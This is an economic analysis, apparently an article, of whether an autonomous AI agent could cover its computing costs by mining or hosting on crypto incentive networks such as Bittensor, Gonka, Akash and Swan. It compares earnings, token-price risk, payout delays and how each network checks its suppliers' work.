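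| Subnet | What the day's figures show | At $250 per TAO |
|---|---|---|
| Ridges | 107.65 TAO for the top miner | $26,900 |
| Affine | 76.88 TAO for the top miner | $19,200 |
| Targon | 35.23, 27.79 and 27.09 TAO for the top three | $6,800 to $8,800 |
| Lium | 11.4 TAO each for nine miners | $2,850 each |
| Chutes | 10 TAO or more for each of the top ten | $2,500 or more each |
| Hippius, ReadyAI, Zeus and others | 0.2 TAO or less for some or all of those counted | $50 or less |

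The two agents in the full account need about 2.4 and 2.8 TAO a day. The sample consisted of 288 of the best-paid miners on the best-paying subnets, and more than two thirds of them earned less than 1 TAO a day. One TAO would pay for about three and a half H100s for a day. The sample is smaller than 500 apparently because many subnets had fewer than ten miners with non-negligible earnings.

The top miners on Chutes, Lium and Targon earned several times what the agents need, but they presumably ran more than eight GPUs. School of Crypto had no data on their costs and wondered how much they took home. Ten TAO is enough to rent about 35 H100s for a day at $2.95 an hour each. A Chutes miner earning 10 TAO a day would make a good profit with 20 rented H100s but lose about $1,000 a day with 50, and the published figure would be the same either way.

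An evaluator who looks only at the top ten miners also won't see how little the others may earn. Suppose that on the example subnet, where miners receive a total of 147.6 TAO a day, ten miners take 10 TAO each. If there are 190 others, they average 0.25 TAO, or $63, a day, which is less than the rent on one H100. Treating the top-ten average as typical would overestimate these miners' income by a factor of 40.

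The article therefore shows that some computing miners collect enough revenue to support an agent, but not that any would profit on rented machines. An older payment cap suggests that some would not. In July 2025, when rents were much lower, Targon's rules limited payment for an H200 to $3 an hour. If that cap still applied, an agent renting H200s at $6.88 an hour would lose at least $3.88 per GPU-hour.

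### Subnets that pay for skill

Instead of selling computing, an agent can enter contests for the best code, model or prediction. Validators run the entries, and cheap electricity gives rivals no advantage. Without the eight GPUs, the agent's daily costs in the account fall to $32 with the open-weight model or $128 with the commercial one, plus whatever it spends on testing. To cover the $32 or $128, it would need to win about 0.1 or 0.4 percent of a $36,900 pool.

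The two largest payments in School of Crypto's sample, which went to the top miners on Ridges and Affine, support this reply. Ridges pays for coding agents, and School of Crypto describes Affine as a subnet for reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and error. Basa claims that an engineer mining on Bittensor can earn tens of thousands of dollars a day, and both miners earned that much at a price of $250 per TAO.

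But hardly anyone else on those subnets earned that much. Only three Affine miners and one Ridges miner reached 10 TAO that day. Under Ridges' winner-takes-all rule, the second-best entry can be nearly as good as the best and earn nothing. At the February prize, the agent with the commercial model would break even if it led on one day in 210. But if it started with $20,000 and never led, it would run out of money after 156 days.

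Competitors may also match the agent's skill. They can buy the same commercial model, and human developers can add their own ideas to it. If 210 equally capable entrants each spent $128 a day on Ridges, the prize would just cover their combined costs, and the average entrant would break even. To expect a profit, an agent needs an advantage that others can't buy, such as a better method for improving its entries.

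An agent may have a better chance of funding itself if it is cheap to run and joins a subnet that pays many miners a little. The open-weight agent costs $32 a day, or 0.13 TAO. On some subnets, including the weather-forecasting subnet Zeus, miners in the sample earned 0.2 TAO or less a day. A miner earning 0.2 TAO would cover the agent's costs with about $18 a day left over. School of Crypto didn't separate miners above 0.13 TAO from those below it, or record what they spent on computing and data, so its figures don't show how many places on these subnets could support the agent. One extra registration at 1 TAO would also wipe out two weeks of surplus.

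Owners of cheap hardware don't always outcompete an agent, because the agent's skill could make up for its higher costs. But the agent would have to keep ranking high enough to be paid, and an evaluator would need to see its results on the particular subnet before assuming it can.

### Staking the starting money instead

An agent that has enough money to start mining could stake it instead. Suppose it has $20,000, or 80 TAO. That is enough to prepay a month's rent on eight H100s, cover registration and leave about $2,800 for running costs until its mining income arrives.

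The simplest alternative is root staking. The TAO backs a validator across all subnets and earns more TAO without exposure to a single subnet's token. Gaspar put root yields at up to 10 percent a year in spring 2026. Flowsniper Research's *The Yield Illusion* (2026) measured a return of 0.65 percent over the 30 days to 10 June, through a validator that charged no fee. On 80 TAO, that is 0.52 TAO a month, or about $4 a day.

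The $4 a day that a $20,000 stake earns is too little to pay for an agent's computing. Covering even the $24 daily reasoning bill would take a stake of about $111,000, and the $120 bill would take about $554,000. The return is in TAO, so its dollar value also depends on TAO's price. A one-day fall of 10.9 percent, like the one in November, would cost a $20,000 stake as much as it earns in nearly 17 months. Root payments can also stop. Gaspar explains that the chain suspends them if the sum of all subnets' prices drops below about 1 TAO, and resumes them when the sum recovers. The sum was 1.30 TAO in summer 2026.

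Staking is still a useful benchmark, because the staker keeps the 80 TAO. With a 2 percent share, the open-weight agent has $92 left each day, about 21 times what it would get from root staking. With a 1 percent share, it loses $253 a day and spends the $20,000 in 79 days. If the two outcomes were equally likely, mining would lose $80 a day on average, and the agent would be better off staking.

Staking in a subnet's own alpha beat root staking in only 31 of 127 subnets over the same 30 days, according to Flowsniper Research's data. The advertised yields were much higher than for root staking, with a median of 54 percent a year, but the median staker ended up 7.2 percent poorer in TAO, earning 3.6 percent in extra alpha while the alpha price fell 10.1 percent against TAO. Flowsniper Research trades on Bittensor for a living and expected this result. A different month could look better, since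 the five best subnets returned between 97 and 265 percent. But the data leave out trading costs and subnets that closed during the period, and including them would make the typical result worse.

These losses affect miners too, because their pay arrives as staked alpha. Alpha held for those 30 days lost 7.2 percent of its value in TAO on Chutes, 16.1 percent on Lium and 28.8 percent on Ridges, staking yield included, but gained 52.4 percent on IOTA. With a 2 percent share, the open-weight agent's surplus is 13 percent of its income. If it held each day's pay for a month before selling, a loss like the one on Chutes would take about half of that surplus, and one like Lium's would take all of it.

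## Whether the income would last and how many agents it could support

The agent with eight rented GPUs earns $738 a day from a 2 percent share of a $36,900 pool and spends $580, leaving $158. Its share is worth about 2.95 TAO a day at an alpha price of 0.05 TAO. If that price and its costs stay the same, the agent covers its costs as long as one TAO sells for at least $196.

### TAO's price in 2026

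TAO crossed that line several times in 2026. It began the year at around $220, according to a Grayscale filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *BTC Vs. TAO*. AMBCrypto's *Why analysts believe Bittensor's 'income desert' could trigger TAO rerating* gives a February low of $145, and by March the price had risen to about $345. The price was back near $200 on 8 June, according to BanklessTimes' *Bittensor TAO Price Targets $240 Reclaim as Fundamentals Build* (2026). FXStreet (2026) reported a rebound the following week that ended near $290.

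TAO rose from about $190 in late July to about $230 around 23 August, according to two German advertorials, *Bittensor Prognose 2026, TAO fällt auf 190 Dollar vor der Grayscale-Frist* (2026) and *Bittensor Prognose nach dem Sprung auf 230 Dollar* (2026). It reached $264.83 on 7 September, according to Bevah's *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (2026). It was about $250 in late October, and the one-day fall of 10.9 percent in November took it from $215.66 to $192.07, according to Brooks.

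The table applies these prices to the same agent, with alpha at 0.05 TAO throughout.

| 2026 | TAO price | Break-even share | Left each day with a 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February low | $145 | 2.7% | −$152 |
| March | $345 | 1.1% | $438 |
| 8 June | $200 | 2.0% | $10 |
| Mid-June | $290 | 1.4% | $276 |
| Late July | $190 | 2.1% | −$19 |
| Late August | $230 | 1.7% | $99 |
| 7 September | $265 | 1.5% | $202 |
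| Late October | $250 | 1.6% | $158 |
| 16 November | $192 | 2.0% | −$13 |

An evaluator would have found this agent profitable in March and losing money in July, even if its work and its ranking among the miners were the same on both dates.

Alpha's price in TAO can fall as well. With TAO at $250, a 40 percent fall cuts the miners' pool from $36,900 to $22,140 and raises the break-even share from 1.6 to 2.6 percent. The agent with a 2 percent share then loses $137 a day. Gaspar reports larger falls, with some leading subnets' tokens losing 80 to 90 percent between spring and the end of 2025. After an 80 percent fall, the agent would need a 7.9 percent share to break even.

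### The cash reserve

An agent that pays its bills in dollars needs savings to get through such periods. If its pay loses a fraction f of its dollar value for D days, the reserve it needs is

$$R = D \times \max\big(0,\; C - (1-f)\,sM\big)$$

where C is its daily cost ($580) and sM is its normal daily income ($738). A 40 percent fall that lasts 30 days takes about $4,100, and one that lasts 90 days takes $12,300. If the pay stops altogether, for example because validators start to burn it, the agent needs $17,400 for a month.

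Saving $158 a day, the agent would need 78 days to cover the 90-day fall. The open-weight agent in the late-2026 account has $92 left each day. The same fall would cost it $16,600 over 90 days, which would take about half a year of normal income to save. TAO alone fell 42 percent between March and 8 June, so neither agent could count on half a year of normal income before a fall.

After a 40 percent fall in the token price, the agent earns $443 a day, $37 less than its GPUs cost. An agent that rents by the hour could limit its losses by switching them off, but it may then lose its slot and have to start again if the price recovers. An agent that has prepaid a month's rent should keep mining, since stopping wouldn't get the rent back.

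The agent also has to keep its reserve in something that holds its value when TAO falls. A reserve of 50 TAO was worth $12,500 in late October and $9,600 on 16 November, when the agent's income had fallen too. Bitcoin would have been no safer, since it dropped from $81,000 on 5 November to $55,000 on 21 November, according to CryptoPotato's *Viral Altcoin Explodes by 40%, Bitcoin (BTC) Reclaims $60K*. A stablecoin avoids most of this risk if the agent can exchange TAO for one.

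A large reserve makes self-funding harder to judge. An agent with $20,000 from a sponsor could lose $137 a day for 145 days and still pay every bill on time. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the agent's balance is rising or falling, and whether the change comes from its earnings or from the price of tokens it already held.

### Who pays for the miners' income

Customers' money supports alpha's price when a subnet uses its revenue to buy its own token. The rest of the support comes from investors and the chain's own purchases. Miners' income depends on how useful the service is when customers provide most of the money, but if most of it comes from investors, that income can fall even if the service stays just as good.

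The best-known estimate of how little customers provide is for Chutes and comes from a critical report on Bittensor by the crypto research firm Pine Analytics. The site Own Your Mind dates the report to 24 March 2026. According to AMBCrypto, Pine calculated that Chutes received 14.4 percent of the TAO emission, or 518 TAO a day, worth about $52 million a year. *Bittensor and TAO* compares this with Pine's figure for verifiable outside revenue, $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year, so the network was creating $22 to $40 in TAO for every dollar from customers. Chutes was charging 85 percent less than DeepSeek and Together AI, but Pine estimated that without the subsidy it would have to charge 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as such centralized rivals.

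Seth Bloomberg of the investment firm Unsupervised Capital disputed the criticism in March. TAO Daily's *"The $TAO Bear Case" and the Rebuttal* summarizes his reply. He pointed out that miners receive alpha and none of the TAO. He put Chutes' revenue at $1.3 million in 90 days, or about $5.2 million a year, and said that Chutes was then getting no TAO emission at all. According to another TAO Daily article from March, Chutes' emission was at a low but was still the highest on the network. These accounts can't all describe the same date. Emission changed quickly under the rules of that time, so Pine and Bloomberg may have used figures from different dates.

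An estimate based on alpha avoids this dispute. DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto projects' finances, put the price of Chutes' alpha at $10.83 in August. At that price, with the default rates and no burn, miners would receive about $32,000 a day, or $11.7 million a year, and all participants together would receive $28.5 million a year. In June, DefiLlama counted $481,708 in fees over 30 days for the Bittensor services it follows, or about $5.7 million a year. Even if Chutes earned all those fees, its revenue would be a fifth of what its participants would receive and half of what its miners would. This gap is much smaller than Pine's but still large.

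Suppose Chutes earned the full $5.7 million a year and spent it on alpha, participants sold all their pay, and nobody else bought. The price would have to fall to $2.17 per alpha, a fifth of the August price, for the day's revenue of $15,600 to buy the day's 7,200 alpha. Miners would share $6,400 a day, and an agent with daily costs of $580 would need 9 percent of that, compared with 1.8 percent at the August price.

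Bittensor's defenders answer that the subsidy is meant to build a market. Gaspar reports their view that high emissions attract the best miners, and notes that AI labs also rely on investors' money before they make a profit. Bloomberg expects most subnets to fail but thinks the network needs only a few that earn well. In *Bittensor's AI Compute Subnets Collectively Reach $20M ARR*, he put the combined revenue of Chutes, Targon and Lium at an annual rate of $20 million, about three months after they began charging.

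He may be right about Bittensor as an investment. An investor can hold 20 subnets' tokens for years and profit if one succeeds, but an agent has to pay for its machines every day, whichever subnet it works on. It also can't assume that customers who came for a subsidized price will stay. *Bittensor and TAO* asks whether Chutes' users would move to centralized companies without the subsidy or just stop using Chutes, and its miners would lose those customers either way.

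Pine warned that when emissions halved in late 2026 or 2027, Chutes' prices would roughly double or its miners would leave. The next TAO halving isn't due until about 2029 and won't cut miners' pay, but alpha halvings could still have the effect Pine described on the oldest subnets.

An evaluator also has to check what a revenue figure includes. The $17 million a year that Gaspar gives for Bittensor consists of registration and transaction fees, so much of it comes from miners and subnet owners rather than customers. DefiLlama's *TAO* repeats an unverified estimate of $43 million in usage revenue for the first quarter of 2026, over seven times what DefiLlama's own fee count implies for a whole year. If Bittensor adopts Gamma, a proposal described by BrandingBuzz.Agency, subnets could pay one another with emissions, so one subnet's revenue could come from another's subsidy. Usage claims need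 checking too, since Own Your Mind found that reports of explosive growth at Chutes in March didn't fit the figures that outsiders could verify from February to April.

### Covenant's exit

Bloomberg's reply included an example of how one subnet's success helps the others. Attention to Templar, a subnet that had trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, had helped raise the price of TAO, which increased miners' budgets across the network by about 70 percent. Covenant AI, the lab behind Templar, left Bittensor in April.

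Covenant ran Templar, Grail and Basilica, three of the 15 most valuable subnets. Gaspar says that Covenant sold all its subnet tokens when it left, and that the three subnets' prices fell by as much as 40 percent almost instantly. TAO fell 24 percent within hours, while BTC-ECHO reported a fall of 18 percent for the day. Gaspar, who discloses a financial interest in Bittensor's subnets, considers many of Covenant's accusations against co-founder Jacob Steeves refuted. Gaspar also reports Steeves' claim that the lab was trying to use Templar's success to raise money.

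Miners lost income even though they had no part in the dispute. If the 40 percent is a fall against TAO, pay on the worst-hit subnet lost about 54 percent of its dollar value, because TAO fell too. With a fall that large, the agent with a 2 percent share would go from a daily surplus of $158 to a daily loss of $243, and it would need $21,900 to cover 90 days of losses. Spreading its machines over several subnets would have protected it from part of the fall in alpha but not from the fall in TAO.

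Other people soon began training a smaller model on Templar's old subnet, so a miner there might have found work again. Steeves proposed that owners lock up tokens to keep control of their subnets, which would make a sudden sale harder, but Gaspar notes that an owner could still sell locked tokens privately.

A subnet can also disappear. When all 128 places are full and someone registers a new subnet, the chain closes the one with the lowest smoothed token price among those more than four months old. This can happen at most once every two days. It particularly threatens an agent that is cheap to run and looks for a subnet where many miners earn a little, because subnets with low token prices close first.

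### What copies would earn

A subnet's miners share a pool that doesn't grow when more of them join, so the fact that one agent can support itself doesn't mean a thousand copies could. At $580 a day each, a daily pool of $36,900 supports at most 63 such agents, and only if they are the subnet's only miners.

Competition from other miners makes the number of agents much smaller. Suppose the subnet pays in proportion to capacity and its miners run 400 H100s, eight of which belong to the agent. The agent then makes copies of itself. Each copy adds eight GPUs and has to pay for its own reasoning, while the other miners keep their 392.

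| Agents, including the original | Share for each | Left for each per day | Left for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | $158 | $158 |
| 4 | 1.89% | $116 | $465 |
| 7 | 1.79% | $79 | $553 |
| 14 | 1.59% | $6 | $80 |
| 15 | 1.56% | −$3 | −$52 |

The group makes the most profit with seven agents. An eighth would make a profit, but it would reduce the combined profit of the other seven by more than that. With 15, every agent loses money. The network could support fewer agents than this suggests, because other miners may add machines too, or more, if some of them leave when their pay drops.

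Copying itself is also a wasteful way for an agent to expand. If one agent could manage all 56 GPUs with no more reasoning than it needs for eight, it would pay for one agent's reasoning instead of seven. It would have about $1,150 a day left, twice as much as seven separate agents combined. Copies are worth even less on a contest subnet, because identical entries compete for the same prize.

### A ceiling for the whole network

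The copies could instead spread out over Bittensor's 128 subnets. By default each subnet creates the same 2,952 alpha a day for its miners, so the sum of all alpha prices gives the value of all miners' pay. Gaspar puts that sum at 1.40 TAO on 1 May 2026, and his valuation of 330 TAO at $92,000 three days later implies about $279 per TAO:

2,952 alpha × 1.40 TAO × $279 ≈ $1.15 million a day

At $580 a day per agent, this would support just under 2,000 agents if they replaced every other miner on the network. In August, DefiLlama's *TAO* listed an average alpha price of 0.0103 TAO across 128 subnets and a TAO price of $212, figures it marks as unverified. At those prices, the same method gives a ceiling of about $825,000 a day, enough for 1,420 agents. Nearly 570 agents would have become unable to pay for their computing in about three months, even while earning the same amount of alpha.

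Both ceilings are theoretical and don't account for miner burn. In mid-April, 67 subnets were burning nearly all their miners' pay. If those subnets' tokens were worth as much on average as the others', accounting for these burns lowers the May ceiling to roughly 950 agents. Including partial burns would lower it further.

The calculation also assumes that miners could sell everything at the quoted price. At May prices, all participants together received about 10,080 TAO worth of alpha a day, while the chain created 3,600 TAO. If they had all sold, prices would have dropped unless traders supplied the difference, and few subnets had enough traders to do so. Gaspar reports that only four subnets could absorb a trade of $1 million or more without the price moving by more than 2 percent, and that the 20 largest holders accounted for most of the trading on more than a third of subnets.

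Customers' money would support far fewer agents than the May ceiling. That ceiling comes to $421 million a year, about 74 times the fees that DefiLlama counted in June. If miners received all of those fees, the fees would cover 26 agents at $580 a day each. Bloomberg's figure of $20 million for three subnets would cover 94. The other agents under the ceiling would depend on investors and on newly created TAO.

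### Income that grows with demand

Where customers pay for each request, a new agent doesn't have to lower everyone else's income. If demand doubles, twice as many agents can each earn the same amount, which can't happen in a subnet's pool unless the price of its token rises. But any fall in the market price for requests directly reduces operators' income.

Darkbloom, which sells spare computing on people's Macs, pays its operators this way. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reported in October 2026 that the network had told operators to expect lower revenue as the price of text tokens fell. The median income among its 50 best-paid operators was $159.86 a month, or $5.26 a day. The article estimates that this would drop to $1.23 a day if earnings fell by 77 percent, as the price of Anthropic's tokens had in under five months. However, Macs on Darkbloom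 can't run Anthropic's closed models, and the price of open models may have fallen by a different amount.

The cheapest reasoning bill in the accounts above is $24 a day. Five Macs earning the October median would cover that, or 20 after the projected fall, not counting the cost of electricity or the Macs themselves. After a 77 percent price cut, customers would have to buy more than four times as much text to keep operators' total income the same. Companies are using far more tokens than before, according to Tom's Hardware, but Darkbloom's operators can't count on getting that work. Their main client, OpenRouter, has begun to favor faster machines, which puts anyone without a top-of-the-line Apple chip at a disadvantage.

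## How other networks pay for machine-learning work

Darkbloom's operators earn what customers pay for requests, while Bittensor's miners divide a fixed amount of new tokens. Other incentive networks pay suppliers for running a customer's job, for proven capacity, or for helping to train a model. What a network pays for largely determines how it checks the work and whether suppliers earn more when demand rises.

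### Payment for each job

On Akash, customers pay suppliers to rent computers. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, puts these rents at about $1 million for the first quarter of 2025. That is about $11,000 a day across all suppliers, which would cover 19 agents with costs of $580 a day each if they were the only suppliers. Revenue in dollars fell over the following quarters, partly because Akash's token, AKT, lost value. Income from customers can therefore still depend on a token's price.

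An agent that rents its machines would be a reseller on Akash. In autumn 2026, Akash advertised H100s at $2.73 an hour, while the implied rent elsewhere reached $2.95. An agent that rented at $2.95 and charged $2.73 would lose $42 a day on eight GPUs, even if customers used them around the clock. If the GPUs stood idle a third of the time, it would lose $217 a day. The agent could do little to charge more, because customers run their own software and pay only for the machine.

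Suppliers who own their hardware are in a better position, and Akash has been trying to recruit more of them. In February, Akash (2026) opened early access to Homenode, which lets people rent out a home computer with an RTX 4090 or 5090, two powerful consumer graphics cards. Owners of other cards have to join a waiting list. The owner installs a dedicated operating system from a USB drive, and the machine starts in a locked-down environment meant to protect customers' work. An agent could perhaps manage the machine's account, but a person would have to buy the computer, plug in the drive and pay for the electricity, and could unplug the machine at any time.

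Swan Inference pays suppliers for running models, so an agent could use its judgment to choose which models to offer. According to Swan Inference's *Computing provider v2*, a new supplier connects to the network, passes an automatic benchmark, waits up to a day for approval, deposits collateral in dollars or cryptocurrency, and then starts earning. Swan bases a further reward on the number of tokens a supplier processes for real users, and advises suppliers to look for popular models with few competitors. An agent that checks demand every hour might do this better than a person who checks once a week. But Swan can reject a supplier, and an approved supplier may not receive any requests.

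Even where customers pay, suppliers often earn part of their income in newly created tokens. Render, which sells GPU time, destroys tokens as customers use the network and creates new ones for suppliers. Wu reports that Render was still creating more tokens than it destroyed, though the gap narrowed sharply in 2025. The ratio of tokens destroyed to tokens created roughly measures how much of suppliers' pay comes from customers.

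### Payment for capacity

Some networks pay suppliers to keep machines available whether or not customers use them. This lets new suppliers earn before they have customers, but it also gives people a reason to register machines that don't exist. In 2024, attackers flooded the GPU marketplace io.net with fake devices. Wu found 327,000 devices still registered there, a count that includes old registrations as well as fakes, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 of them (0.6 to 2.1 percent) were active on a typical day.

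Honest suppliers lose money to fake ones whenever they share a fixed reward. They also bear the risk of a small, volatile token. In May 2026, io.net's token rose more than 50 percent in 24 hours, to a market value of around $60 million (Meulien, 2026, *AI Compute Demand Is Outpacing Supply, And Crypto Networks Are Stepping In*). A token this volatile can also fall fast enough to wipe out a supplier's profit margin in a day.

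Gonka, a network for running open models, pays for capacity but tests it every day. Its suppliers, called hosts, earn a coin called GNK. Gonka's *Glossary* describes three kinds of test:

1. At the end of each epoch, a period of about 24 hours, all hosts run a timed test called a Sprint at the same moment. They use a model whose inner layers the network has scrambled with a random number taken from the latest state of the blockchain, so nobody can prepare the answers in advance. A host's weight for the next epoch is proportional to the number of test inputs it processes.
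2. Surprise tests during the epoch check that the machines are still there. A host that shows half or less of its Sprint capacity gets no reward for that epoch.
3. Hosts rerun a random 1 to 10 percent of the jobs done for customers. A host with a good record has fewer of its jobs checked.

The surprise tests are meant to catch a host that rents eight GPUs for the Sprint and returns four an hour later, and the random checks are meant to catch faked answers. If hosts recheck 1 percent of jobs, someone who fakes 100 of them has a 63 percent chance that at least one is rechecked. At 10 percent, it is almost certain. Even when a faked job is rechecked, the fake is difficult to detect if the host has only swapped in a slightly compressed version of the right model.

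Hosts recheck jobs after customers have their answers, so rechecking doesn't slow the service. A host caught cheating loses its rewards for the whole epoch, and Gonka refunds the customer. Hosts can't choose to check only their friends' jobs, because a secret random number determines which jobs each host checks, and the host must commit to that number before the epoch begins. The host reveals the number when it claims its pay, and the chain confirms that it used the number to pick the jobs.

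One large advantage over Bittensor is that an agent's capacity is measured automatically, so the agent doesn't have to wait for validators to notice it or worry that they favor others. It could have its full weight after a single Sprint, compared with a week on Chutes.

### How a host loses its pay

Gonka penalizes unreliability more harshly than Chutes, where a day's outage costs about a day's pay. According to Gonka's *Rewards*, a host that misses more than about 10 percent of its requests in an epoch loses all its earnings for that epoch. A host must also claim each epoch's reward during the next epoch. Its software tries automatically and retries every 30 minutes if it fails, but the network destroys any reward not claimed by the end of that next epoch. A host that is down for one full epoch therefore loses that epoch's pay and can lose the previous epoch's as well. A host that loses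 its secret number also loses the reward, even if it did all the work.

The deposit matters less, at least for now. A host gets 20 percent of its weight without one and must back the other 80 percent with GNK. Gonka's *Collateral* gives the required amount as

$$\text{deposit} = \text{weight} \times (1 - 0.2) \times 4.2$$

The required deposit is in ngonka, each a billionth of a GNK. A weight of 1,000 needs 3,360 ngonka, worth far less than a cent. If that example reflects the real settings, losing the deposit matters little, and the main penalty for cheating or downtime is lost pay. Hosts could vote to raise the requirement, so an evaluator should check the current value on the chain. A new host needs to get at least a little GNK from elsewhere, because coins the network hasn't released yet don't count toward the deposit. Without any GNK, it would start with a fifth of its weight.

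### What a host earns

Each epoch, the network creates a set number of coins and divides them among hosts by weight. After n epochs, the number is

$$323{,}000 \times e^{-0.000475\,n}$$

Gonka's daily payout of GNK tokens to hosts shrinks by about 16 percent a year and adds up to 680 million GNK over the network's lifetime. The main network opened at the end of August 2025, so mid-October 2026 was around epoch 415, when hosts together received about 265,000 GNK a day.

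GNK trades as a "wrapped" token, which represents the original coin on the Ethereum blockchain. Around 18 October, one Bitcoin was worth about 401,000 wrapped GNK (CoinGecko, 2026). If Bitcoin's price was then close to its 5 November price of $81,000, one GNK was worth about $0.20 and a day's new coins were worth about $53,000.

$53,000 covers a day's rent on about 750 H100s at $2.95 an hour, or 940 at $2.35, the price that SemiAnalysis reported in March for a one-year contract. Gonka's founders said the network had gathered far more, the equivalent of over 10,000 H100s, in U.Today's *$50 Million Fundraising, ChatGPT Competition and Decentralized AI*, an interview from January 2026. Divided among 10,000 H100s, October's coins come to 26.5 GNK, or $5.30, a day for each GPU, which costs $71 a day to rent. An agent with eight H100s would earn $42 a day and spend about $590 on rent and an open-weight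 model for its reasoning.

The founders' figure is self-reported and was months old by October, so the network may have shrunk since. But it would have to lose more than 90 percent of its capacity before a host renting at $2.95 could break even. Someone who already owns an H100 and has no better use for it could still gain, since $5.30 is about three times the cost of the electricity. Other hosts may be mining at a loss because they expect GNK's price to rise.

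Customers have supplied little of this money, at least in the network's first six months. According to a press release TechBullion carried in December 2025, models on Gonka would be free to use for the first 180 epochs, which lasted until about the end of February 2026. During that period, hosts earned only new coins. They now also receive the fees developers pay, in proportion to the computing they do, so a busy host can earn more than an idle one with the same weight.

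### Six months' wait for the money

As of March 2026, Gonka releases both each day's pay and customers' fees in equal parts over the following 180 epochs, or about six months. This delay would cause an agent more trouble than any of the tests.

A host that earns r a day can spend only r/180 after the first day, 2r/180 after the second, and the full r from day 180. If its earnings exactly equal its costs, it needs starting money to cover about 90 days of costs, or roughly $52,000 at $580 a day. On Chutes, where the score builds up over a week, an agent with the same costs would need about $2,000 plus the registration fee.

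A profitable agent has the same problem. Suppose an agent on Gonka somehow earned $738 a day and spent $580, like the agent with a 2 percent share of the well-paid Bittensor subnet. Its bills would exceed its released pay for the first 141 days, and it would need about $41,000 to cover the gap. At a steady income, it would recover that sum about 14 months after starting. But by then the yearly decline in new coins would have removed most of its $158 daily surplus, unless GNK's price rose or other hosts left.

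The delay also increases the agent's exposure to the coin's price. After six months, the network would be holding about 90 days of the agent's pay, worth around $66,000 in this example. A 40 percent fall in GNK would reduce that by $26,000, and the agent couldn't sell beforehand. But the delay would help if the agent switched off its machines, because it would keep receiving coins for another six months, which might pay for its reasoning while it looked for other work.

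Once the network releases the coins, the agent still has to sell them. In June 2026, Gonka's *FAQ* stated that no exchange listed GNK and warned of fake listings, including on CoinGecko. DexPaprika's *WGNK/USDT Pool* lists a pool, created on 9 June, for trading wrapped GNK against a dollar stablecoin, with reserves of about $768,000. Before relying on a quoted price, an evaluator should confirm that the quoted token can be exchanged for real GNK.

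The pool was small compared with what hosts were earning. FXEmpire's *Wrapped Gonka* gives a price of about $0.256 on 2 July, which made a day's new coins worth roughly $71,500. If half the pool's June reserves were in dollars and it worked like the simple Bittensor pools described earlier, selling a day's coins at once would have brought in about 16 percent less than the quoted value and lowered the price by 29 percent. The pool was on Uniswap V3, where traders can concentrate their money around the current price, so the loss could have been smaller or larger. An agent with eight GPUs would barely move the price by itself, but other hosts would be selling too.

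### Who changes the rules on Gonka

Hosts vote on changes in proportion to their weight. An agent with eight of 10,000 H100s would have 0.08 percent of the vote. Gonka's *Voting power eligibility* describes an exception for a few guardian nodes, which receive extra power so that nobody can cheaply take over the young network. Their extra power equals the other hosts' total multiplied by a set factor. If that factor were one half, the guardians would hold a third of all power, enough to stop the other hosts from reaching 67 percent.

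The votes can change an agent's income within weeks because they determine which models count toward pay. By the end of October, three models counted: MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Hosts had retired Qwen3-235B, the network's original model, and had dropped Kimi K2.6 only months after adding it. A host that doesn't run an approved model can assign its vote on that model's tests to another host. According to Gonka's *Multi-Model PoC*, a host that does this loses about 5 percent of its weight. It loses about 10 percent if it refuses to assign the vote, and can lose 15 percent if it does nothing.

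These deductions apply to each model separately. If they add up, an agent that runs one of the three models would lose about 10 percent of its weight by assigning both its other votes, or up to 30 percent by doing nothing about them. Some of this loss would probably reduce its pay too. An agent that assigns a vote may still face the 15 percent penalty if the host it chose goes offline. After an incident in July 2026, Gonka withdrew its earlier advice to choose guardian nodes.

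The network also weights each model's work by a factor that it adjusts over time. Gonka's *Network updates* (2026) set a target of a third of the computing for each model and normally change each factor by 0.5 to 5 percent per epoch. If too many hosts run one model, a week of the largest normal cuts would lower its factor by 30 percent. An agent would have to check these figures every day and be ready to switch models, much as a Bittensor miner has to follow its subnet's scoring code.

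### Payment for training

In training, customers can't buy anything until the model is finished, so until then the contributors' pay has to come from new tokens or from somebody who finances the run. The best-known result comes from Bittensor, where more than 70 independent operators trained Covenant's 72-billion-parameter model. Wu calls this the largest decentralized training run of its kind to date and reports that the model matched commercial open-weight models on standard benchmarks. The run is evidence that strangers can do useful training together, but it doesn't show that they can make a living from it.

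Gensyn, long known as a project for decentralized training, has become a network for AI oracles and information markets, according to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*. An oracle here is an AI model that decides a question for a blockchain program, such as whether an event happened. In the markets, people and agents bet on the answers. The filing lists three roles for Gensyn's token, none of which is paying for training: buybacks funded by market fees, staking, and votes on the network's rules.

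An agent could still earn money on Gensyn, but mostly by betting well. Its winnings would come from other traders, after fees, so agents as a group could not cover their computing costs this way unless other traders kept losing. An agent could also earn a small payment for routine work. Market fees collect in a vault, and whoever triggers the vault's purchase of Gensyn's token receives 1 percent of the tokens bought, which is $100 on $10,000 of fees. But anyone can trigger the purchase, and a simple program can do it as well as an agent with an expensive model.

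Gensyn's method of checking work is more useful to other networks than its way of paying for it. The same model can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, which makes it hard to tell whether a supplier has substituted a cheaper one. Gensyn's software produces bit-for-bit identical results on all the hardware it supports, so anyone can check a result by repeating the computation. Allen and colleagues describe another method, in which the supplier attaches a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Checking the proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the work. Either method would protect an honest agent from competitors who skimp on the computation, without making the agent depend on anyone's opinion of its answers.

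### Comparing the designs

The table includes two Bittensor subnets for comparison. Chutes serves models and IOTA trains them.

| Network | Source of the money | Method of checking | Capital tied up | Who can change the rules | Does income grow with demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash Homenode | Customers' rent, with some token rewards | Restricted hardware and a locked-down operating system | The supplier's own machine | Akash's developers choose which home machines can join | Yes, if customers rent more hours |
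| Swan Inference | Running models, with extra rewards tied to real traffic | Benchmark and approval before work starts | A deposit in dollars or crypto | Swan controls admission | Yes, through more requests |
| Gonka | New coins, plus customers' fees | Daily timed test, surprise tests, random rechecks | A very small deposit, but about 90 days' pay awaiting release | Hosts, by computing power, with extra power for guardians | Fees do; new coins gain only if GNK's price rises |
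| Chutes | New alpha | Validators' scores | Registration fee, sometimes partly a deposit | The subnet's owner and Bittensor's developers | Only if alpha's price rises |
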